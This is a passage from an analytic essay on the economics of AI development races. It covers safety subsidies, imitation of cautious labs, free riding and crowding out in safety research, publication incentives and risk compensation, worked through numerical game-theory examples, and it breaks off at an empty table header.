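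A very large subsidy improves safety whichever developer receives it. The other developer can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can stop worrying about performance and put its cheap computing power into safety. This holds only if higher performance brings no reward beyond winning, which is doubtful for companies that earn more from better models.

These conclusions come from solving the model for many sets of parameter values, not from a general proof. If they carry over to AI companies, extra money is least likely to help when it goes to a lab that is slightly more careful than its rivals and roughly level with them. It does more good if the lab's rivals hardly take safety seriously, or if the money puts the lab so far ahead that they stop trying to catch up.

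### Competing on safety

In all of these models, safety slows a lab down and does nothing to attract customers. But if customers, recruits or regulators reward safe developers, cutting corners raises a lab's chance of winning by less. If resources put into safety attract at least as much business as the same resources put into capability, cutting corners doesn't raise that chance, and a developer that would rather win than lose has no reason to do it.

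A market that rewards safety doesn't necessarily make rivals copy a safe newcomer, however. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, use a race in which two developers share a market worth 4 in each round. Safety precautions cost 1. An unsafe developer skips them, works 1.5 times as fast and takes a correspondingly larger share of the market. But with probability P the market finds out, and the unsafe developer earns nothing that round. Its rival then takes the whole market, unless the market has caught the rival too. Leaving aside the final prize and the risk of disaster, a developer's average earnings per round are:

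| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0.6 + 2.4P |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 2.4(1 − P) | 2(1 − P²) |

A developer facing an unsafe rival earns more by being safe once P is above about 43 percent, because it can win all the rival's customers if the rival gets caught. If the rival is also safe, there are no such customers to win, so P has to be above about 58 percent. When P is between these two levels, a developer earns more by being safe if its rival is unsafe, and unsafe if its rival is safe. A safe newcomer would then serve the customers who want safety, and its competitor would earn more by staying unsafe.

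With these payoffs, a safe newcomer raises its rival's standards only if it also raises P. It might do so by publishing tests that outsiders can apply to every company's models, or by showing regulators what precautions are practical. If this raised P from 50 to 60 percent, safety would become the rival's better choice. A good reputation would win the newcomer business, but it wouldn't make competitors safer if people examined them no more closely than before.

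The timing of a launch matters too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch a new AI product immediately or test it first and launch later. If a product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

As an illustration, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the products are unsafe, and that both are safe or both are not. Serving the whole market for one period earns 1 if the product is safe and costs 4.5 if it isn't, so launching without a test loses 0.1 on average in the first period. Tests catch every unsafe product, and a firm that launches first keeps 60 percent of the market after its rival joins. Over two periods, a firm can expect to earn:

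| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm launches now** | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| **Firm tests first** | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Each firm does best by copying the other. If each expects the other to launch early, both launch early and earn 0.35, although they would earn 0.40 if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If one firm made a believable promise to test first, the rival would wait too.

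This effect disappears if the first firm to launch has a slightly larger advantage. If that firm keeps 65 percent of the market, launching against a rival that waits earns 0.42, so the rival's caution becomes an opportunity to launch first. Poor tests can also remove the effect. Suppose tests catch only half of unsafe products and the first firm to launch keeps 55 percent of the market. If its rival waits, a firm expects 0.34 from launching and about 0.06 from waiting. If its rival launches, the firm can learn from what happens to the rival's product, and waiting becomes slightly better than launching (0.36 against 0.35). One firm's caution therefore prompts the other to launch early.

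The model also contains a direct reward for safety. If both firms launch and only one product is safe, its maker has the whole market in the next period. This reward shrinks when firms build their products in similar ways, because the products then tend to fail together. Choi and colleagues also find that similar technology makes a race to the bottom more likely.

Both models assume that customers notice a failure and can then switch to a competitor. This is reasonable for leaked data, unreliable answers or help with fraud, and companies may well compete to avoid such failures. It is much less reasonable for a catastrophe that destroys the market itself. Customers cannot easily reward a lab for preventing a loss of control that has never happened, so market pressure may improve everyday safety while doing little about the largest risks. Regulators would have to supply the missing incentive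 by requiring evidence of safety before a launch or making developers liable for more of the harm they might cause.

### Do players match a safe rival?

A lab may also copy another's behaviour without working out whether that would benefit it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to imitate whoever is earning the most. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, as long as the risk of a setback from unsafe work is above 33 percent. But imitation spreads safe behaviour only when this risk is above 78 percent.

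Developers who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move don't change this result. In a short race, an unsafe opponent gains a lead in the first round, and a developer that matches its speed afterwards never catches up. Copying does more good in long races, where income earned during the race matters more than the final prize, especially when regulators rarely catch unsafe work.

Cimpeanu and colleagues use the same race but place developers in a network where a few have far more connections than the rest. They make some developers always choose safe development, starting with the best connected, and call them safety zealots. In short races where safety is best for everyone, a small number of well-connected zealots sharply reduces unsafe development. In long races, a single zealot among 1,000 developers is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where the risk is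 so low that faster development would have been better for everyone.

Zealots have this influence because a well-connected developer takes part in many races at once and many others can imitate it. The few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so they are closer to a network where everyone has the same connections. Such networks do little to reduce unsafe development in short races. The zealot result may therefore fit a large lab surrounded by many smaller companies better than it fits the frontier.

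People seem to respond to a safe opponent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but risked losing everything, and that risk rose with their share of unsafe choices.

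The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on what both players had done in the previous round. A cautious competitor could therefore make its opponent more careful both by playing safe and by letting the opponent get ahead, but falling behind would give the cautious player more reason to take risks.

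Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference to behaviour, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. The later findings are correlations, so they don't prove that one player's safe move caused the other's. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one competitor's mistake ruins everyone.

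Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game. The opponent's last move was the main predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's moves, as it was for people. GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players, and two Gemini models responded more to the level of risk.

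## Who produces safety research that everyone can use?

A cautious lab that only slows itself down gives its rivals a weak reason to slow down too. If it also publishes what it learns about safety, rivals can make their systems safer without changing their attitude to risk. How much this helps depends on how much safety research the rivals would have done anyway, and how much they keep doing once they can read the cautious lab's.

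### The incentive to leave it to others

The economist Mancur Olson describes the basic problem in *collective action* (2008). When a benefit reaches everyone in a group, each member receives it whether or not it contributed. If one of ten identical members acts for the group, it bears the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so it does far less than the group would want. Small groups can do better, because each member's choice visibly affects the others and they have reason to bargain.

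*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this reasoning to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, so it may underinvest and rely on others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects the shortage to be worst in exploratory research, which has high upfront costs and produces ideas that others can use, rather than in marginal improvements to established methods such as RLHF, which companies have refined extensively. In a survey Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This fits the theory, but the survey measured opinions rather than how much safety research companies do.

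### What one generous lab adds

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how free riding works. Suppose the hazard is h without any safety knowledge, and the labs' pooled safety knowledge, S, cuts it to h × exp(−S). The hazards in this example are small enough to be nearly equal to probabilities. Each lab would lose V in a catastrophe, and a unit of research costs c.

A little more research is worth V × h × exp(−S) per unit to the lab that does it. The lab stops when this falls to c, which happens at

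S = ln(Vh/c)

If n labs decided together, they would count all their losses and continue to

S = ln(nVh/c)

If h is 10 percent and V is 27.2 times c, labs acting alone stop at S = 1.0, which leaves a hazard of 3.7 percent. Three labs acting together would continue to S = 2.1 and reduce the hazard to 1.2 percent. They would do even more if they also counted losses to people outside the industry.

The first formula does not include the number of labs, so adding another identical lab does not increase total safety knowledge. Varian gets the same result for the reliability of computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Total effort stays constant as identical contributors join, while the ideal total rises.

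If a cautious lab joins and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 3V, it does safety research until S = 2.1. Its rivals want no more than 1.0, so they stop doing safety research, an effect called crowding out. The cautious lab publishes 2.1 units but adds only 1.1 to the total, because its rivals no longer supply their 1.0. Someone who looked only at the lab's publications might credit it with cutting the hazard from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, but the hazard was already down to 3.7 percent before the lab joined.

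Varian shows that in this kind of model the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always supplies everything. A lab that is no more worried than its rivals but can do research at a third of the cost would have the same effect. If the newcomer is only slightly more worried, nearly all its work replaces work that others would have done. For example, a lab that counts a catastrophe 10 percent more heavily than its rivals publishes 1.1 units of research, but 1 unit replaces their work, so the total rises by only 0.1.

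The cautious lab might prefer to do no research. If it could convince its rivals that it would do none, they would supply 1.0 themselves, and its expected loss would be 3V × 3.7 percent, or 3.0c. If it supplies 2.1 instead, it expects to lose 1.0c and spends 2.1c, for a total of 3.1c. A lab would prefer to supply the research only if it counts a catastrophe more than about 3.15 times as heavily as its rivals do. A large company with a modest safety team could make the threat to do no research believable, but a lab founded to work on safety could hardly do so.

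### What keeps rivals' own research going

The example assumes that a rival can use every published result as easily as its own. If it can use only 30 percent of what the cautious lab publishes, it gets 0.63 units from the lab's 2.1 and does the other 0.37 itself to reach the 1.0 it wants. The published work then crowds out less of the rival's own research, but the rival's systems are no safer than they would be without it. They become safer only if the rival can use more than about 48 percent of the published work. A rival's continued spending on safety is therefore poor evidence that published research has made its systems safer.

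Some safety work is specific to one lab, such as testing a particular model or protecting it from theft. Published general research doesn't replace this work if the two address different dangers. A rival that splits its safety effort evenly between lab-specific work and general research would then drop at most half of that effort in response to a published paper.

Limited budgets also weaken crowding out, though not by much. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) reviews the three economists' 1986 model, in which each contributor divides its income between a public good and private spending. Someone else's contribution then has the same effect as extra income. If the cautious lab has a single rival that would put a tenth of any extra income into shared safety research, that rival cuts its own contribution by 0.9 units for each unit the lab publishes. With three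 such rivals, all still contributing, the total rises by less than 0.04 units for each unit published.

The model also implies that investors cannot increase total safety research by moving money to a more careful lab if both labs pay for shared safety research before and after the move. If they move $10 million, the first lab cuts its spending on that research by $10 million and the second increases its spending by the same amount. To increase the total, the money has to come from a lab that was contributing nothing, or from outside the industry.

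In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni taxed some participants to pay for a public good, and they reduced their voluntary contributions by less than the theory predicts. Andreoni attributes this to a private benefit that people get from giving. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) also points out that the pure theory fails for charity, because it implies that the share of people who give shrinks towards zero in a large population. Companies may not enjoy giving, but a lab that gains recruits or customers from its safety research has a private reason to continue it after a rival publishes.

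A lab also has a technical reason to keep a safety team. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms do research partly so they can learn from other people's research, so spillovers can increase how much research an industry does. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, call a firm's ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. A firm builds this capacity by doing its own research.

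Suppose a rival with no safety researchers can use half of the 2.1 published units, while one that does 0.3 units of its own research can use all of them. Without a team, the rival reaches a safety level of 1.05 and expects to lose 0.95c. With one, it reaches 2.4, and its expected loss plus research costs total 0.55c, so it does better by keeping the team. The rival does much less research than the 1.0 units it used to do, but its systems end up far safer.

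Absorptive capacity also limits who benefits. Aghion and Jaravel note that countries with little of it cannot use new knowledge and fall further behind. If the same holds for labs, published research helps least at companies that have never hired capable safety researchers, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

### Research that labs pay for together

Rivals can avoid free riding by agreeing on research budgets. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. A fraction of each firm's research also lowers the other's costs. The table gives the model's solution for one illustrative case (a − A = 100 and bγ = 2 in the paper's notation).

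| Share of research that spills over | Research per firm, each choosing alone | Cost saving per firm | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Cost saving per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.3 | 31.6 | 15.9 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 80% | 17.5 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 56.3 |

When firms set their research levels independently, raising the share of research that spills over to a rival from 20 to 80 percent cuts each firm's research by a third. Each firm's costs still fall by the same amount, because it gets more from its rival's research. Larger spillovers weaken the incentive to do research but let rivals use more of it, so a drop in research spending doesn't prove that the industry knows less.

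Firms that decide jointly how much research to do will do more of it only when more than half spills over. Below that level, one firm's research mainly takes customers from the other, so firms that cooperate do less of it. In a correction printed under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that generic research tends to spill over more than applied development. Published work on how to understand or control AI models looks generic in this sense.

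The case for joint funding is even stronger for safety research that guards against a shared catastrophe, because everyone benefits when a rival becomes less likely to cause a disaster, while a rival whose costs fall can take customers from other labs. Labs that agreed to coordinate such research would therefore do more of it, even if little of it spilled over. The one-half threshold matters for research that also has commercial value, such as making models more reliable.

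Agreements need a way to stop members from leaving the cost to others. Olson uses the term "selective incentives" for rewards that go only to contributors or penalties that fall only on those who don't contribute. Trout describes how the American nuclear industry found such an incentive after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry's reputation. Plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and collects good practices. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to the institute's members, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums.

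Trout proposes something similar for AI: a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they would own together. The insurer would have its own reason to fund safety research, and no developer could avoid paying its share. It would be unlikely to fund entirely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' products. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has a stake in the proposal. The nuclear precedent is real, but it also depended on government regulators who could shut down a plant.

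### One discovery or the least careful lab

The models so far put all safety knowledge into one pool. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) shows that a public good can also depend on a single contribution. A best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution, as when one laboratory finds a cure, while a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest, as with the lowest section of a flood wall.

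Once one lab has worked out how to detect deception in a model, a second lab gains little by rediscovering the method. But knowing the method doesn't protect anyone from a lab that never applies it.

The benefit of a cautious lab's safety research depends on how much it protects other labs' work too. In the example with three rivals, the cautious lab might apply 2.1 units of safety work while each rival applies 1.0. If the best lab's work protects everyone, the hazard falls from 3.7 percent to 1.2 percent, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. If each lab separately accounts for a quarter of the hazard, it falls to 3.1 percent, a reduction of 0.6 points. If the least careful lab determines the outcome, the hazard stays at 3.7 percent.

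In the weakest-link case, the cautious lab wouldn't go above 1.0, since care beyond its rivals' level has no effect. Free riding is less of a problem here, because a lab that cuts its effort lowers everyone's safety, including its own. Hirshleifer finds that weakest-link goods are less undersupplied than ordinary public goods, while best-shot goods are more so. The danger is that if every lab expects the others to stop at 0.5, none gains by doing more.

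The distinction also determines whether an extra lab raises or lowers the hazard. Suppose labs' costs per unit of safety work are spread evenly between 0.5c and 1.5c. When the lowest-cost lab determines the total, adding a fourth lab lowers the average hazard by about 7 percent, because the new lab may have lower costs than the other three. When the highest-cost lab determines it, adding a fourth raises the hazard by 4 percent. Varian finds more generally that adding contributors makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up and less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest one.

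A cautious lab can improve safety at the weakest link, the least careful lab, by publishing tools that make precautions cheaper. If a tool halves the cost of precautions for the least careful lab, that lab raises its safety level by 0.7 and the hazard halves. A cheap, reliable test that any company can run may therefore prevent more harm than a deeper discovery that only the best labs can use. This assumes that the careless lab puts the savings into safety rather than into building something more powerful. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes the latter response from crowding out.

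### Why publish, and why withhold?

The worked example treats doing research and sharing it as one decision. In practice, a lab can use its research to protect its own systems without sharing it.

Suppose a lab has a finding that would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point if rivals used it. The lab counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. Publishing would also lower its chance of winning a prize worth 600 by one percentage point, perhaps because the finding helps rivals' products. The lab would gain 5 and lose 6 by publishing, so it keeps the finding secret. A lab that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 3,000 would gain 15 and lose 6, so it would publish. Secrecy is wasteful for the industry, because the chance of winning that one lab loses goes to another, while three labs like the first would together gain 15 from the lower risk.

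A less worried lab may decide to publish safety research because doing so helps it recruit. Researchers who want colleagues elsewhere to read their work may prefer an employer that lets them publish, and Amodei says responsible practices help Anthropic hire. But a lab that publishes to attract researchers has an incentive to favor work that impresses them, which isn't always the work a careless competitor most needs.

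Reputation is a less dependable motive. A lab that publishes can distinguish itself from its rivals, but part of its reputation is shared with them, because one careless developer could cause an accident that turns the public against all AI companies. Trout points out that companies have an incentive to free ride on this shared reputation as well. Concern for it can lead companies to share safety information, but also to hide it. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and when embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

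A lab may also publish to influence the rules. Varian finds that ordinary liability for damage does not generally produce enough care when the weakest contributor determines safety. Setting a standard of due care and making those who fall short pay for the harm works better. A regulator or court needs to know which precautions are feasible before it can set such a standard, and a lab can show that a precaution is feasible by publishing a working method. Once such a standard is set, the lab's rivals have to meet a requirement that the lab already meets. This benefits the lab commercially and would also raise the level of care at the least careful company, which voluntary publication cannot guarantee.

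However, publishing safety research can also create capability spillovers. Blomquist and colleagues add that governments might want safety tools kept private to preserve a technological lead over other countries, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. A lab has the most reason to withhold safety work that also improves its products, which may include some of the methods its rivals would most want to adopt.

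### Does safety research need a frontier lab?

Anyone can supply a public good, so a university or non-profit that published the same 2.1 units would crowd out the same 1.0 and add the same 1.1, without putting another competitor in the race. But Anthropic argues that some safety research is possible only with frontier models, and that interpretability in particular requires building them in-house.

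The history of the field gives this claim mixed support. Trout traces research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems to Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, and research on testing models for dangerous capabilities to Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR. Both organisations are non-profits, and both groups used models that other organisations had built. Trout traces modern interpretability to a project by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI but studied an old image-recognition network that was free to download.

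These examples show that important lines of research can begin without a frontier model or a frontier lab, but not that outsiders can finish the work. Blomquist and colleagues agree with Anthropic that some critical safety measures may require advanced capabilities. They also note that computing power, funding and specialised staff are scarce, and that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. An outside group may therefore lack the means to test its ideas even when it has permission.

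Outsiders who rent access to a model can test how it behaves, but they usually can't inspect its internal workings or change how it was trained. Labs could give selected researchers deeper access, which would let them study frontier models without the need for another frontier company. But that access would depend on companies whose products might look bad as a result of the research. Safety teams at existing labs already have the models, but their employers may give their research less money or refuse to publish it.

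Only the research that needs a new frontier lab counts in favour of starting one. Suppose that outside researchers and existing safety teams could have reached S = 1.5 with the same people and money, and that the cautious lab reaches 2.1. The extra 0.6 units lower the hazard from 2.2 to 1.2 percent, a reduction of one percentage point. If nobody else could have improved on 1.0, the reduction would have been 2.5 points. The one-point reduction has to outweigh whatever danger the new competitor adds.

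## When safety gets cheaper, do rivals become safer or push further?

A lab whose precautions become cheaper may spend the savings on a more powerful system, or release one sooner. Economists call this risk compensation. People take more risk because an activity has become safer, which offsets some or all of the safety gain. This differs from crowding out, in which a lab does less safety work of its own. In a few models, risk compensation is so strong that safety research makes the world more dangerous.

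### One lab with no rivals

Risk compensation can happen without any competition. A simple model from an online forum post has outsiders do an amount S of safety work, after which a single lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the system. A catastrophe is worth 0. The lab therefore maximises

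exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff from success by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops when the two are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, which gives C = S − k

(If S is smaller than k, the lab deploys nothing.) Putting this value of C into the survival formula gives

chance of survival = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−1 + k/S)

As long as k is positive, the chance of survival falls as S rises. With k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If outsiders double their safety work to S = 4, the lab moves to C = 3 and the chance drops to 47 percent. If the lab had stayed at C = 1, the chance would have risen to 78 percent.

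The lab could have doubled its capability without any extra risk, but it chose to triple it. When S doubles, the lab wants its payoff, C + k, to double too. Since k is positive and stays the same, C has to more than double. If k were 0, C would exactly double, and the chance of survival would stay at 37 percent however much safety work anyone did. Safety work reliably helps in this model only if k is negative, meaning the lab thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

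The lab's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 because the larger benefit outweighs the added danger. People who share the danger but not the benefit are worse off.

This result depends on capability having no upper limit. If the lab cannot go beyond C = 3, because of cost or the state of the technology, safety work eventually pays off:

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of survival |
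|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |

Safety work must triple, from 2 to 6, just to restore the original chance of survival. Aviation has followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be few crashes. Early improvements made flying common enough for crashes to increase. Later improvements made each flight much safer because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

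One reader of the post objected that AI companies are not holding back much. A lab that already goes as fast as it can cannot respond to safety work by speeding up, so the work reduces risk without being offset. The post makes a similar guess about the present, but predicts that compensation will grow once AI systems offer enormous benefits along with large dangers, because labs would then have a strong reason to hold back and a lot to gain from speeding up.

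Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models until it had stronger safeguards, which is some evidence that at least one lab limits its releases for safety reasons. Better safeguards then led it to release more. That may still have been worthwhile, because the safeguards also protected the people who used the models.

The effect also depends on the kind of safety work. In the formula above, extra safety work helps a very capable system more than a modest one, so it encourages the lab to deploy a more capable system. Suppose instead that S is 2, the lab deploys a system with C = 1, and a new method raises the chance of survival at that level from 61 to 78 percent but does nothing for stronger systems. The lab then has no reason to deploy a stronger system, and the full gain in survival remains. But companies already have good reasons to make the systems they are about to sell safer, so outsiders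 who work on the same problem are more likely to duplicate what a company would have done anyway.

### When every lab learns the same method

In its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) poses a puzzle about shared research. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. The puzzle is why the risk did not fall.

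In a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, companies may become safer or push further when safety gets easier to achieve. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, explains this with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that keeps the same performance becomes safer. But it can instead use the breakthrough to perform better at its old level of risk, or to take on even more risk. If its rivals do so, it has to follow or fall behind.

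An illustrative race between two labs shows how rivalry can use up the whole gain. The winner gets 3, the loser gets 1 and a catastrophe gives both labs 0. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and both benefit from the same safety knowledge, S. Lab 1 maximises

exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S) × (1 + 2C₁/(C₁ + C₂))

When the labs are level, a little more capability raises a lab's payoff from success by a proportion 1/(4C) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. Both labs therefore choose C = S/4. The chance of survival is then exp(−2C/S) = exp(−½), or 61 percent, whatever the value of S.

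When the labs' safety knowledge doubles, each builds a system twice as capable, and the danger doesn't change. The labs don't benefit either, since each still has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1.2. The single lab in the earlier model at least got something it valued in return for the risk, but here each lab's extra capability only cancels out the other's.

The gain lasts only once the labs reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. If neither lab in the example can go above C = 1, they reach that limit at S = 4. Doubling safety knowledge again, to 8, then raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent. A breakthrough that takes the labs past S = 4 therefore makes them safer, but a smaller one may achieve nothing.

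Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already moving as fast as they can. A moderately careful company still has room to speed up and may use the improvement to do so. This is partly good news for a cautious lab that hopes to help through its publications, since its most reckless rivals would offset the least of any safety gain by speeding up. But those rivals may also lack the researchers to apply the work.

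A safety method that also helps researchers develop new technology raises the limit on performance, so even companies already at the limit can offset part of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation expects this offset to be smaller than when companies are far from the limit.

In rare cases, total risk in the model is higher than it would have been without the breakthrough. This requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for how performance determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. The safety gain can disappear entirely under less unusual conditions, as the example of the two labs shows.

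Cheaper computing power lowers the cost of performance as well as safety, so its effect differs from that of cheaper safety alone. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises the work of Jensen and colleagues, considers identical labs that buy both with the same computing power. Cheaper computing power makes these labs safer only if increasing spending on both equally raises safety more than performance. If safety takes up a growing share of computing power as systems become more capable, lower prices make the race more dangerous.

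### Making the most dangerous option safer

Sometimes a technology is so dangerous that competitors prefer to leave it alone. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study what happens when somebody makes it safer. In their model, two states race to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that learns enough masters the technology and can use it without risk.

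Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both states, and losing is worth −e, where e is the enmity between them. In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the leader runs a 5 percent risk of disaster each time it uses its weaker version. The table shows how the states behave in the safest equilibrium and the overall chance of disaster, calculated by solving the model.

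| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and use weaker versions if the laggard catches up | Just under 4% |
| About 17–20% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits; both use their most powerful versions if they draw level | 9–10% |
| Below about 17% | Both always use their most powerful versions | About 18% near the threshold, and falling as the technology gets safer |

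Suppose engineers cut the risk of the most powerful version of a weapon from 22 to 16 percent. Each use is safer, but the overall chance of disaster rises from under 4 to about 17 percent because both states now think the weapon is safe enough to use. Further improvements lower the overall chance, but even if the weapon's risk falls almost to 5 percent, the overall chance is slightly above 5 percent, still higher than when the weapon's risk was 22 percent.

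Competitors can weaken or reverse a safety gain by taking more risk if they are not yet using the riskiest technology available. Once they are using it at every stage of the race, making that technology safer always reduces the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they will accept more danger to avoid losing. Safety research is therefore more reliably useful between bitter enemies, although their race is more dangerous. Between friendlier competitors, safety has to improve more before the research does any good.

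Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until doing so would substantially reduce the danger. Another option is to make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one. Waiting goes against the usual case for publishing early, and it is hard to do well because researchers rarely know how close a competitor is to changing its mind.

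The sudden jumps in the table are also partly due to each state having so few options. An AI company can release a model to a few customers, restrict some of its uses or delay it by a month, so its response to a safety improvement is likely to be more gradual. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about great powers competing over security technology, where a state may leave a weapon unused for years. A company that needs revenue from its next model has less freedom to wait, so there is less restraint for a safety improvement to remove.

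### A faster race gives back part of the gain

The offset is smaller in Gan's model of the takeoff period, in which three labs race at full speed with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan varies the safety yield, the amount of safety knowledge that a month of safety research produces. A lab that adopts a better research method from a rival would have a higher yield. The third column shows how much the labs choose to put into capability research after the yield changes.

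| Safety yield compared with the baseline | Chance of catastrophe if research stays at 50% | Research share the labs choose | Chance of catastrophe after they respond | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% | |
| 1 (baseline) | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

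A 25 percent higher yield would cut the risk by 12 percentage points if the labs kept their old speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls by only 9 points. Most of the benefit remains at all the higher yields in the table, unlike in the models where competition removes it entirely.

The labs speed up because delay has become less valuable to them. Racing labs accept another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. With a higher yield, each month of safety research removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but there is also less hazard left to remove. Above the baseline yield, the second effect is stronger, so at the old speed another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by less than 0.083, while the commercial reward for arriving early is unchanged.

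The offset is only partial because extra spending does little to speed up research. Raising the research share from 50 to 61 percent shortens the 18-month takeoff period by only about five weeks, since quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. The labs in the earlier examples could increase capability in step with safety, but Gan's labs face diminishing returns.

In the top row of the table, where the yield is three quarters of the baseline, safety research is so slow that waiting for it achieves little, and labs race at maximum speed. Raising the yield to the baseline makes them slow down, and the risk falls from 89 to 75 percent. Had they stayed at maximum speed, it would have fallen only to 81 percent. Better safety research can therefore make rivals more patient or less patient, depending on how productive it was before. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026),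 which uses a different kind of model, also finds that faster safety progress favours restraint.

A regulator could also order labs to do more safety research. Gan considers a rule that makes every lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 percent. Safety knowledge then grows about 1.6 times as fast. If capability research stayed at 50 percent of computing power, solving Gan's equations gives a risk of about 46 percent. Instead, labs raise capability research to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers. The risk falls only to 54 percent, because the extra capability research cancels about a quarter of the reduction. Under a 10 percent rule, labs raise capability research to 59 percent and the risk is 67.5 percent.

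This probably overstates how far labs would go, because labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, while a real company that stopped serving them would soon run out of money. The comparison with a speed limit is more informative. With the same 25 percent safety share and a common rule on research, the risk is 4 percent.

### What decides the size of the offset?

Whether a lab responds to better safety by going faster depends most on how far it is below its maximum speed, since a lab already at its limit cannot speed up. This limit appears even in Gan's table, where the share of the safety gain that is lost stops growing once labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research.

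*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when the contest is more sensitive, meaning that small leads count for more. But a sensitive contest also pushes labs towards their capability limit, where safety gains last. The table returns to the two-lab example, with capability limited to 1, and varies how much having twice its rival's capability improves a lab's odds of winning.

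| Odds of winning with twice the rival's capability | Survival at S = 2 | Survival at S = 4 | Survival at S = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
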